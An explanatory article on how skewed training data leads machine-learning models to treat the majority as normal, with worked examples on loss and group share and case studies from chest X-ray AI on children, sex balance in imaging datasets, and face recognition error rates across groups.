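# How narrow training data gives AI models a narrow idea of what is normal

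## How a training set becomes a model's idea of normal

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers collect the examples, called training data (X-rays with diagnoses, photographs with captions, pages of text), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit them well. The training data also determines what the model treats as ordinary. If most of the patients, faces or homes in it are of one kind, the model may do badly on other kinds, or may produce the common kind unless someone asks for another. Researchers have documented these problems in medical imaging, face recognition, image generation and chatbots. The causes differ, and more data fixes only some of them.

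### A precedent in colour film

Photography had a similar problem decades before machine learning. According to NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), Kodak sold almost all the colour film in the United States in the mid-1950s, and it began supplying printers to independent photo labs after the federal government acted against its monopoly in 1954. The printer came with a colour print of a studio model and negatives of the same picture. The lab made its own print from the negatives and adjusted the printer until the result matched Kodak's print. The first model was Shirley Page, and labs kept calling the cards "Shirleys" even when other models posed for them. In the early years, all the models were white.

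Lorna Roth, a media scholar who has researched the cards for years, says in Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016) that dark faces came out muddy, ashen, or so close to black that only the eyes and teeth kept any detail. Photographers who turned up the light for darker sitters overexposed the pale ones beside them, which spoiled many class photographs. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), Roth also attributes the problem to a bias towards light skin in the film emulsion itself. Kodak did widen the film's range of browns, but its executives told Roth they were responding to complaints from a chocolate company and furniture makers.

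Many of the cards carried the word "normal", which probably described the exposure, the amount of light that reached the film. A 1998 Kodak data sheet for professional film lists printer control negatives in sets of five: very under, under, normal, over and very over. Bob Shanebrook, author of *Making KODAK Film*, describes the older sets in the same terms in *NPR story on Kodak Shirley Negatives*, a thread on a photographers' forum where he posts as laser. Writers often take "normal" as a label for the woman's skin, as Jane McCredie does in a column for the medical magazine InSight+. The 1998 sheet doesn't prove what somebody at Kodak meant in 1955, but the precedent doesn't depend on the label. Labs made white skin the working norm by tuning their machines to one complexion and running everybody's film through the same settings.

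### Loss and group share

Training scores a model's outputs with a *loss function*, which compares the output for one example with the right answer and returns zero for a perfect output and a larger number for a worse one. Ordinary training looks for the model settings that make the average loss over all the training examples as small as possible. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

Now suppose that the examples come from several groups, and call each group's fraction of the total its share. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the data as this kind of mixture. The average loss then splits into one term per group:

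**average loss = (share of group 1 × loss in group 1) + (share of group 2 × loss in group 2) + …**

where "loss in group 1" means the average over that group's members, and the shares add up to one.

Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the training data. A change to the model that cuts the large group's loss by one unit cuts the average loss by 0.95, while the same improvement for the small group cuts it by only 0.05. So a change that helps the large group by one unit lowers the average as long as it hurts the small group by less than nineteen, and the training procedure will make it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any false data. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term *representation disparity* for high overall accuracy with low accuracy for a minority. Their standard example is a speech recogniser that works well in general but badly on minority accents.

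This trade-off only arises when the same input calls for different answers in different groups, though. Otherwise, what the model learns from the majority also works for the minority, and each group's share of the data hardly matters. In an example from a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturers varied the mix of genders and incomes in a sample of data on lung disease in India and found little change in accuracy: a difference of 4% between high and low incomes for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and none for asthma or allergic rhinitis. A lopsided dataset is a reason to check for a problem, but the check may not find one.

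A model's errors can also change each group's share of the data used to train later models. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service with two groups of 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy for both. Users left in proportion to the errors they met, and the developers retrained the model on those who remained. Small random differences in accuracy caused slightly more users to leave one group, and the next model fitted that group slightly worse. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from that group was left, and the other group made up most of the training data.

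### One guess for a hundred people

For example, to see how the formula affects a model's answers, we can imagine 100 people, 95 with a value of 10 and 5 with a value of 20 on, say, a clinical measurement. The model must give a number for one person without any information about them.

Suppose first that the loss is the *squared error*, the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. For a guess *g* the average loss is

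**0.95 × (g − 10)² + 0.05 × (g − 20)²**

and it reaches its minimum at the ordinary average, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5. At that point the pulls of the two groups balance: 95 people each half a unit away on one side, 5 people each nine and a half units away on the other, 47.5 against 47.5. The five have moved the guess by half a unit out of a possible ten. Their own loss is 90.25 each, against 0.25 for a member of the majority. And 10.5 is nobody's value.

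With *absolute error*, the plain distance, the best guess doesn't shift by even half a unit. Each unit it moves from 10 towards 20 adds 0.95 to the average error through the majority and subtracts only 0.05 through the minority, so it stays at exactly 10. It would stay there even if the minority were 49% of the population, because the best guess under absolute error is the median, the middle value when everyone is put in order, and the median is always in a group that has more than half the population. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point with two groups at −1 and 1. Under squared error, the best guess moves gradually between them as their shares change, while under absolute error it is at the larger group's value whenever one group is larger.

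Many systems choose one of several possible answers instead of producing an in-between number. A classifier picks a category, and a text generator picks a word. One common rule is to always return the most likely answer, which here is 10. Another is *random sampling*, which draws answers with the same frequencies as in the data and so returns 20 one time in twenty.

| Shares of the two groups | Best guess, squared error | Best guess, absolute error | Most likely answer | Random sampling |
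|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 in 5% of draws |
| 60 and 40 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 20 in 40% of draws |
| 51 and 49 | 14.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 in 49% of draws |

Always choosing the most likely answer turns a minority of 5%, or of 49%, into 0% of the output. This exaggeration of the data comes from the rule for choosing an answer, which a developer picked. Sampling keeps the proportions, which matters a good deal for image models. But it gives the answer 20 to a random twentieth of everybody, so each of the five people whose correct answer is 20 still has only one chance in twenty of getting it, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5%.

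Developers can also minimise the loss in the worst-off group instead of the average loss. In this example, that gives a guess of 15, which is five units wrong for every person and raises the average squared error from 4.75 to 25. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a similar method that needs no record of who belongs to which group, because it gives extra weight to any example with high loss. In a text-autocomplete test with paid online workers, it raised satisfaction among minority users. *Representation Matters* (2021), which studies how the make-up of a training set affects each group, treats weights and shares as complementary. A developer can collect more examples from a group or give each one more weight. Either helps when the model must give every group the same answer, but no choice of weights can make a single number right for everyone.

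### When the input reveals the group

A model can avoid this trade-off by giving the two groups different answers. If each person in the example is marked A (the 95) or B (the 5), a model that can use the mark can answer 10 for A and 20 for B. These answers minimize each group's loss without raising the other's, and the average loss drops to zero. The 5% share is still in the formula, but it no longer affects which answers are best, because the model can choose each group's answer separately.

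For that to work, the input had to reveal the group, and there had to be enough examples of B to learn from. Either condition can fail on its own, so the two failures need different names.

A **coverage gap** is a failure that occurs when the model has too few examples of a group to learn it. In the simplified version of the example, one B would have been enough because all the Bs are identical, but members of real groups vary. If values scatter around 10 and 20 with a standard deviation of 4, an average over 95 people typically misses the true centre by about 0.4, and an average over 5 people by about 1.8. Chance in collecting the data can make the gap worse. A random sample of 100 from this population will contain two Bs or fewer about 12% of the time. A random sample of 20 will contain no Bs more than a third of the time, and the model then can't learn anything from the mark that identifies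 them.

A model's *default* is what it assumes or produces when the input leaves a trait, place or setting unstated. Under the most-likely rule, the default is the majority, whatever the model has learned about anyone else. A **default error** occurs when the model can handle a group when told, but assumes the majority when not told. Here the model has learned both values, but it returns 10 when someone leaves the mark off.

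A group can also be partly revealed. Suppose the mark is missing but the input contains a hint, such as a turn of phrase or a background detail, that appears for all five members of the minority and ten of the majority. Five of the fifteen people with the hint have the value 20, so the hint raises the probability of 20 from one in twenty to one in three. The most likely answer is still 10, so all five get the wrong value even though the input contained information about them.

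Stating the group and checking the errors again separates the two failures. If the errors go away, the model had learned the group and was defaulting to the majority. If they stay, a coverage gap is the first thing to suspect. The two failures also have different remedies. Lecture slides from NC State (2021) sort the causes of unequal error by what fixes them. A larger training set reduces *variance*, the error that comes from small samples. Only additional input features reduce *noise*, the error that remains for any model at any sample size. A coverage gap is mainly a variance problem. The missing mark is a noise problem, so a million more unmarked people in the same proportions would not change the best guess. The slides also describe how to check for variance by training on subsets of increasing size, plotting performance against size, and fitting a curve. If a group's error is still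 falling at the largest size, more examples of that group should help.

A default error is less the data's fault than it might appear. If nothing in the input distinguishes people, 10 is the best single answer under the most-likely rule, and the training data have described the population accurately. Each group's share of the data determines which group becomes the default, but the system's design determines whether it has a default at all and whether it answers confidently without asking for the missing detail.

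### A cut-off tuned on the majority

A third problem can arise even when the model reads every individual correctly. Suppose all 100 people are healthy, and 20 is as healthy a value for the five as 10 is for the rest. A developer wants an alarm for abnormal values and reasonably decides that it may go off for at most 5 in 100 healthy people. A cut-off of 15 meets this limit exactly, but the alarm goes off for all of the five and nobody else. By the earlier formula, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 100% = 5%, so a report that gives only that rate will not show the problem.

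The same cut-off can also miss illness. If a different minority had a healthy value of 5, and illness raised it to 10, the alarm would not go off for its sick members, because 10 is the usual value for the healthy majority.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) places the choice of a cut-off in a separate step after training, called post-processing. So extra examples of the minority won't help if the developer then applies one cut-off to everybody. Separate cut-offs for separate groups might help, provided that the system can tell who belongs to which group and the developer knows what is healthy in each. The labs with their Shirley cards came close to applying one cut-off to everybody, since they fixed the machine's settings on one kind of face and then used them for the whole day's work.

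### Representation bias

Suresh and Guttag, both at MIT, wrote their framework because the phrase "biased data" covers too many different faults to suggest a repair. The seven sources of harm they distinguish include *historical bias*, in which the data accurately record a world that is itself biased. *Measurement bias* comes from using a poor proxy, such as using arrests to measure crime. *Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for groups in which the same input means different things. *Learning bias* comes from training choices that widen gaps in performance. For example, shrinking a model to save memory tends to preserve the most frequent features and lose the rare ones. *Evaluation bias* comes from the test data, and *deployment bias* comes from the way people use the finished system.

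The remaining source, *representation bias*, is closest to the coverage gap. Suresh and Guttag say it occurs when the development sample under-represents part of the population, and the model then generalises poorly for some of the people it will serve. They give three ways this can happen. Developers may define the wrong population, as when they collect data in Boston for use in Indianapolis. They may sample the right population unevenly, as when only patients who seemed ill enough for further screening have records. Or a group may make up only a small part of the population.

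That last possibility can arise even when the training data is a perfect random sample. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if the model is used on exactly the same population, it will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients because it has less data on them. Suresh and Guttag put this formally in an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019): representation bias can occur even when the training data has the same distribution as the true population, and so has no *selection bias* in the statistical sense.

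The number of examples matters as well as their share of the data. Five per cent of 400 records is 20 pregnant patients, but 5% of a million is 50,000, which may be ample. Two properties of a dataset therefore need separate names. *Representativeness* is how closely the shares of groups in the data match their shares in a stated population. *Coverage* is whether the data include at least a set minimum number of examples of each group or combination of traits. Everyday usage does not distinguish the two. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found "representative" used to mean typical, proportionate to the population, and inclusive of everyone. These aims can conflict. A developer who adds Bs to the example until they make up half the data improves coverage but gives up representativeness, and also moves the best guess for an unmarked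 person, under squared error, from 10.5 to 15.

The framework also helps in deciding whether more data will fix a problem. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues. One builds a detector for heart attacks, finds that it misses more of them in women, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a system to rank job applicants from their CVs, finds that it marks women down, and adds many more women to the data, but sees no change. The first problem was representation bias. The second was measurement bias, which more records could not fix because the labels were ratings by human assessors, and the added records carried the same assessors' judgements.

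The unmarked version of the 95/5 example doesn't count as representation bias either, because its data are a complete census. It is closer to aggregation bias, which Suresh and Guttag say can produce "a model that is fit to the dominant population". Default errors in general don't fit well into a scheme built around finding faults in samples, since a model can have plenty of examples of a group and still assume the majority when the input doesn't specify a group.

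### False normalisation

Whichever mechanism is at work, the affected person has much the same experience of a system that treats the majority as the standard for everyone. *False normalisation* is a working label for this, not a standard term in the field. It means treating people or things outside the training majority as if they belonged to it, or as faulty versions of it.

The definition has two parts because the error takes two forms. In the first, the system treats the person as if they matched the norm, so it records someone whose value is 20 as a 10. In the second, the system registers the difference but treats it as a defect, so the same 20 sets off an alarm. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian group that works on accessible technology, gives hypothetical examples of both involving disability. A diagnostic system trained on common symptom patterns may miss an illness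 in someone whose symptoms are unusual. A system that scores employees against common work patterns may mark down a person who works in short bursts or uses assistive tools, even when their work is good.

Both forms can occur without a computer. According to McCredie's column, cardiovascular studies long under-represented women, doctors extrapolated from results in men, and researchers have linked the practice to underdiagnosis and undertreatment of heart disease in women. This is an example of the mapping form, which is usually the harder of the two to notice. A doctor or an employee can dispute a false alarm, but when a system records a 20 as a 10, the entry looks like every other 10 in the file, and only someone who already knows the true value can find the error.

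## Chest X-ray models that read healthy children's hearts as enlarged

A healthy baby's heart fills more of the chest than a healthy adult's does, so it can look enlarged by adult standards. *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, *Nature Health*, April 2026) tested whether AI models mistake healthy children's hearts for enlarged ones. The team trained models to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays of adults, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. The models raised false alarms, most often for the youngest children. The team also found very few children in the public datasets that researchers use to build such models.

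### Children in public imaging datasets

Much research on medical AI relies on scans that anyone can download. An earlier preprint by the same team, Erdman, Heller and colleagues' *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), reviewed 46 papers from a conference on AI for medical imaging. Of these, 37 used public datasets, and only one applied its work to children. The team then collected datasets from the sources such researchers use, including large archives, machine-learning contests, benchmarks and lists of the most-cited datasets.

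The published review covers 203 datasets, a third of which give no patient ages. The other 135 hold 512,608 patients, of whom 6,026, or about 1.2%, are children, according to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Children make up about 22% of the US population but account for only about 4% of US imaging examinations, and the second figure is the fairer comparison. The shortage also varies by type of scan. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), an announcement from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study, reports six adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT.

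The low share of children could partly reflect how many datasets come from cancer research, since most cancer patients are adults. Erdman and colleagues checked this by leaving out the datasets with cancer patients, which were more than half the total. The share of children rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

Raising the share to 4% would make the data representative of hospital practice, but Erdman and colleagues argue that the real goal is safe tools for children. Representative data could still cover some ages poorly, because that 4% would have to include everyone from newborns to 17-year-olds. The images also have to show the right part of the body. In the preprint's count, 70% of the children's X-rays came from one contest on estimating bone age. Doctors usually estimate bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which can't teach a model what a baby's heart looks like.

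When researchers merge datasets, the shortage becomes harder to see. Of the 180 datasets in the preprint, 16 reused data from older public ones. Eight of the 16 drew on sources that gave patients' ages, and all eight left the ages out. The training data for MedSAM, a general-purpose model for outlining structures in medical images, combines 26 public datasets into almost 1.6 million examples but includes no information on age. Erdman and colleagues checked the original datasets and estimated that they contained 14 children among 8,508 patients. In a Microsoft Research blog post about the preprint, Lu, Hua and Erdman suggest that some dataset creators may withhold ages because ages could help identify patients. But without ages, nobody can test a model on children separately or give them more weight in training.

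### Heart size in infants and adults

On a chest X-ray, doctors commonly judge the size of the heart by the *cardiothoracic ratio*:

**cardiothoracic ratio = greatest width of the heart ÷ greatest width of the chest cavity**

The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, measured between the inner surfaces of the ribs. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives the normal adult range as 0.42 to 0.50, and a higher value may indicate *cardiomegaly*, an enlarged heart. In newborns, any ratio below 0.60 is normal, according to Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. A heart 5.5 cm wide in a chest 10 cm wide therefore has a ratio of 0.55, which is normal for a newborn but too high for an adult.

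Even in adults, the ratio is only a rough guide. It leaves out the heart's front-to-back depth, and it can change as the chest expands and contracts with breathing, according to *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart*. Doctors also disagree about the limit. *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter* cites publications from the 1980s that treat 0.55 as normal for Black and Asian people.

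Developers don't usually program the cardiothoracic ratio into a neural network. The network learns from X-rays labelled as showing an enlarged heart or not. If all the patients are adults, a boundary near the adult limit fits the labels well. Training doesn't correct mistakes on infants, because no infants contribute to the average loss.

The network may well be able to recognize that an X-ray shows a baby, since other researchers have trained networks to estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray with good accuracy. But a network trained without X-rays of healthy babies has had no chance to learn that 0.55 is normal for them. Stating the baby's age wouldn't supply that knowledge, so this is a coverage gap rather than a default error.

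### The test on healthy children

The team used four public collections of chest X-rays, all mainly of adults (one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States). For each collection, they trained a separate neural network to estimate the probability that an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. The network flagged an X-ray if that probability was above a cut-off. The team used images from the same collections to choose the cut-off with the highest sum of *sensitivity*, the share of sick people the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears.

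Next, they tested the four networks on X-rays of healthy adults that they had kept out of training, and on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a paediatric hospital in Vietnam. Since everyone in the test was healthy, any positive result was a false positive.

Among the adults, the false-alarm rate had no consistent relationship with age. Among the children, it was higher at younger ages, whichever collection the network had learned from. The correlation between age and false alarms was −0.928, where −1 would mean that the rate fell in a perfectly straight line as children got older. The team rescaled each network's error rates before calculating the correlation, so it measures how consistent the pattern was, not how many children the networks got wrong.

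In the preprint of their paper, Lu and colleagues put the error rate as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1, which would mean that the model flagged half of the healthy babies. The published paper's abstract reports "a consistent pattern of age-related bias", and Cincinnati Children's says that children under 2 were the most likely to get a false alarm. Neither gives a percentage, so the age pattern is better established than the 50% figure.

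The high false-alarm rates remained when the team adjusted the contrast of the children's X-rays, which can be low because radiographers often use less radiation on children. The pattern also can't be explained by the children all coming from Vietnam, since it appeared even in the network trained on adults from Hanoi.

The experiment didn't include sick children, so it can't show how often the networks would miss a heart that really was enlarged. It also didn't include a network trained with children, so it couldn't test whether such training would fix the problem. Researchers have made that comparison for other tasks, such as outlining organs in CT scans. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies, including one by Kumar and colleagues that scored organ outlines from 0 (no overlap with an expert's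 outline) to 1 (a perfect match). A model trained only on adults scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on adults, depending on the organ, but between 0.07 and 0.65 on children up to age 2. A model trained on both adults and children scored at least 0.79 for every organ and age group, and did about as well on adults as the adult-only model.

Another study in the review, by Rajaraman and colleagues, suggests that training on children's X-rays helps mainly with the youngest. They trained models to outline the lungs on chest X-rays. On children under 2, models trained on children scored 0.93, while models whose training used adult data scored 0.64 to 0.88. For older children, adult data worked as well or slightly better. A ten-year-old's chest is apparently similar enough to an adult's for what the model learned to transfer, so a dataset can lack children of that age without much harm.

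### Varying the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues published *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* in 2020, six years before the *Nature Health* study. They trained chest X-ray models on datasets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female and tested each model on male and female patients separately.

The team took images from two large US datasets, NIH Chest-XRay14 (112,120 images, labelled with 14 diseases) and CheXpert (224,316 images). Men account for about 56% of the images in the first and about 60% in the second. Each training set drawn from NIH had 48,568 images, and each one drawn from CheXpert had 27,147. The team also used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, so that having more examples of, say, pneumonia in one sex couldn't explain a difference between them. They repeated the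 experiment 20 times with different random selections. The main results come from a network design called DenseNet-121, and the team confirmed the trend with two others, ResNet and Inception-v3.

They measured the models' performance by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Unlike a false-alarm rate, the AUC doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off.

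Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when women made up a quarter of the training set, the average AUC for women across all the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set, and the same was true for men when they made up a quarter. Balancing the data did not measurably worsen results for either sex. For men, a half-male training set worked about as well as an all-male one of the same size, which suggests either that the X-rays of women also helped the models read those of men, or that the all-male set had more men than the models needed.

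Though statistically significant, the loss seems to have been modest. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe the drop in Larrazabal's results as "not large". They ran a similar experiment on detecting COVID-19, with 11 mixes of men and women and six training sets that each covered a single age range. The mix of sexes made only a slight difference, and age had a small but more consistent effect. The test was fairly weak, however, because all the COVID-19 images came from one Spanish hospital group and all the others from a US dataset. A network could have told the two classes apart by differences between the sources, which would hide any effect of sex or age.

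Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two datasets as Larrazabal's team and also varied the share of each sex. They concluded that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps in performance. The models' performance on men relative to women differed strongly between the two datasets. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap should be similar in both, so Weng and colleagues attribute most of it to factors specific to each dataset. This weakens the explanation from Larrazabal's team that male and female chests look different on an X-ray, but it doesn't contradict their experiment. Adding women can raise a model's accuracy for women even if something else, such as how a hospital collected its images, determines which sex the model does better on overall.

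### Brain scans that broke the pattern

Studies of Alzheimer's disease are a harder test of the idea that a model works best for the group that makes up most of its training data. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with MRI brain scans. They trained 50 neural networks to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the number of scans and the proportion of patients with the disease constant.

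Networks trained on more women and fewer men tended to classify scans of both sexes more accurately. For men, this is the opposite of what their share of the training data would predict. The trend was clear only in a second test, in which the networks had to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Petersen and colleagues hypothesize that men and women in the study differed in how far the disease had progressed by the time of diagnosis, and that this made the women's scans more useful for training.

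The team also tested a much simpler model, a logistic regression that used only the patient's age and three brain volumes. Changing the mix of men and women in the training data had no significant effect on this model, and it was more accurate than the neural networks. The researchers chose its four inputs based on what they knew about the disease. A neural network learns its own features from the training images, so it can more easily end up with ones that work only for the people in those images.

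Training on equal numbers of women and men didn't produce equal accuracy either. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, also matched the two groups for age and expected no difference in accuracy between them. The average of sensitivity and specificity was about 88% for women and 79% for men. The network detected 84% of the women with Alzheimer's but only 71% of the men, although clinical tests showed little difference in how severe their illness was. Both teams used the same US collection of scans, so their results are not fully independent.

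These results show that models don't always do worse on the smaller group, and that balanced training data doesn't always make them equally accurate for everyone. They don't weaken the case about babies' hearts much. Men and women with Alzheimer's lose tissue in many of the same parts of the brain, so examples of one sex are useful for the other. But a heart-size ratio that indicates an enlarged heart in an adult can be normal in a newborn, so adult examples can teach a model the wrong answer for newborns. Hua and colleagues tested only networks trained on mainly adult data, so the closest evidence on the effect of adding children's images to the training data is still the work on organs and lungs.

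### Adult tools used on children

Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays, makes the same error. Shin and colleagues ran it on 2,273 images of children at a South Korean hospital, although the manufacturer had developed it for patients aged 19 and over. The program gives each possible finding a score from 0 to 100 and reports those that reach 15, a cut-off chosen for adults. One healthy three-month-old boy had a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.50, well within the normal range for his age, but the program gave him a score of 56 for an enlarged heart.

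A radiologist found 20 enlarged hearts in the whole set. The program caught 18 of them but also raised about 136 false alarms, so only 11.7% of its alarms for this condition were correct. That percentage makes the program look worse than it was, because fewer than one child in a hundred had an enlarged heart. The program correctly cleared 94% of the children without one. When Shin and colleagues left out heart size and all children aged 2 or under, accuracy across the other findings was 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the manufacturer gives for adults.

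In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the program on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany. The program wrongly reported an enlarged heart in 74 of the 886 children who didn't have one, and missed 19 of the 72 who did. The researchers think some of the false alarms came from the thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in young children and can look like part of the heart.

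They also found that the best cut-off for these children, across all the findings, was 44.5 instead of 15. Raising it would have cut the number of healthy children with a false alarm from 134 to about 58, but increased the number of sick children the program missed from 25 to 40. So part of the problem was a cut-off tuned on adults, which a hospital could change without retraining the program. This may not be enough for the youngest children. In a 2024 study that Laborie and colleagues summarise, Shin's team adjusted the cut-offs for children, but the share of collapsed lungs the program detected in those aged 2 or under rose only from 50% to 60%.

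Laborie and colleagues found that adult-trained tools did worse on children in all but two of the 20 studies they reviewed. Some of the largest drops were in finding small lung growths, where sensitivity fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Children's growths also tend to be smaller, which makes them harder to find. One of the two exceptions was a thyroid ultrasound program, which did about as well on children as on adults.

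In most of these studies, researchers ran the software on old images, so its errors didn't affect anyone's care. There is less evidence about what happens in clinics. Doctors often give children drugs and devices that regulators approved only for adults. Erdman and colleagues warn that doctors may do the same with AI, but don't measure how often this happens. In 2022, the American College of Radiology publicly warned that adult-trained programs that sort scans by urgency could move important findings in children down the queue and delay treatment.

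An AI device can be labelled for use in children without having been tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI medical devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Manufacturers had tested 28 of them on data that included children and 22 only on adults. For the other 99, there was no information about the test patients' ages.

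## Face recognition that confuses people outside the majority of its training set

A face recognition program estimates whether two photographs show the same person. A *false match*, or false positive, is when it mistakes two people for the same person, and a false negative is when it fails to match two photographs of one person. False match rates often differ between groups by a factor of ten or more, and several of the groups with high rates are rare in training photographs. Experiments confirm that leaving a group out of the training data makes a program worse at recognising its members. But representing every group equally in the data hasn't made programs equally accurate for everyone, and part of the difference in false matches comes from using the same similarity cut-off for every group.

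### From a photograph to a match

Most face recognition programs detect a face, crop the picture around it, and use a neural network to turn the cropped picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. ArcFace, a widely used method, produces 512 numbers. The network learns from photographs labelled by identity to produce similar vectors for the same person and dissimilar vectors for different people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the trained network has no built-in representation of any particular person. It has usually never processed a photograph of the people it will compare, so it relies on features that distinguished the people in its training set.

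To compare two photographs, the program calculates a *similarity score* from their lists. A common choice is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from the same starting point and measures the angle between the arrows:

**similarity score = cosine of the angle between the two lists**

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, and it falls as the angle between them widens. The program reports a match if the score reaches a cut-off. Raising the cut-off prevents some false matches but makes the program miss more true ones.

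The right cut-off depends on the use. A phone compares a new face only with its owner's, while a police search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database, so small chances of error add up. At a rate of one false match per 10,000 comparisons, a search through 180,000 photographs would produce 18 false matches on average. Some investigators use no cut-off, so the program returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, and a person looks through them.

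### How faces crowd together

If nearly all the people in a training set are white, learning features that vary mainly among East Asian people hardly lowers the average loss, so the network may not learn them. It may then represent many East Asian faces with similar lists of numbers, even if the people look quite different to anyone who knows them.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, so we can draw every face as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Two photographs of the same person are 20 degrees apart because the lighting and expression differ. The nearest strangers are 40 degrees apart in the majority but only 25 in the minority.

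| Pair of photographs | Angle | Similarity score | Result with a cut-off of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, either group | 20° | 0.94 | Match (correct) |
| Two strangers, majority | 40° | 0.77 | No match (correct) |
| Two strangers, minority | 25° | 0.91 | Match (wrong) |

A developer who tests only the majority will be satisfied with a cut-off of 0.85, which is about halfway between the scores for strangers and for the same person. That cut-off produces a false match in the minority, while 0.92 would work for both groups in this example. But in real data, some photographs of the same person also get low scores, so a higher cut-off would miss some true matches.

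If the closest two strangers in the minority were only 15 degrees apart, they would score 0.97, higher than two photographs of the same person, and no cut-off could sort the pairs correctly. To fix this coverage gap, the network would need better features, and probably more examples of the minority to learn them from. At 25 degrees, the network can tell people apart, and the false match comes from a cut-off tuned on the majority.

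Scores from real programs are shifted in a similar way. Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, tested four algorithms on photographs of white and East Asian people from one US university. All four needed a higher cut-off for East Asian faces to reach the same false match rate as for white faces. The AUC, which summarizes accuracy over all possible cut-offs, hardly showed a problem, and for the two most accurate algorithms it was above 0.999 for both groups. But at the very low false match rates that security systems require, all four were less accurate on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues note that the vast majority of systems nevertheless apply one fixed cut-off to everybody.

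### Programs from different countries

If crowding comes from the training data, algorithms from different parts of the world might do best on different faces, since developers often train on the photographs that are easiest to get. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) tested this idea in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, using algorithms from a 2006 US government competition. They combined the scores of eight algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm, and those of five from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one. They compared the two on about 3.4 million pairs of white faces and 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces. At low false match rates, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces.

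A second test was less clear-cut. It used only 80 pairs, matched for age and sex, and measured accuracy across all cut-offs. Both algorithms did better on white faces, though the gap was far larger for the Western one. Phillips and colleagues suggest that all the developers had probably trained on images from an earlier competition, in which 70% of the faces were white and 22% East Asian. The East Asian teams, they suggest, may have added more East Asian faces. They call this explanation tentative and couldn't check it, because the developers had submitted finished programs without their training data.

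Public concern grew after 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from photographs of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two US universities, reports that one of the programs misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, but journalists often cited the study as evidence about face recognition.

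In 2019, Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from US government databases. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

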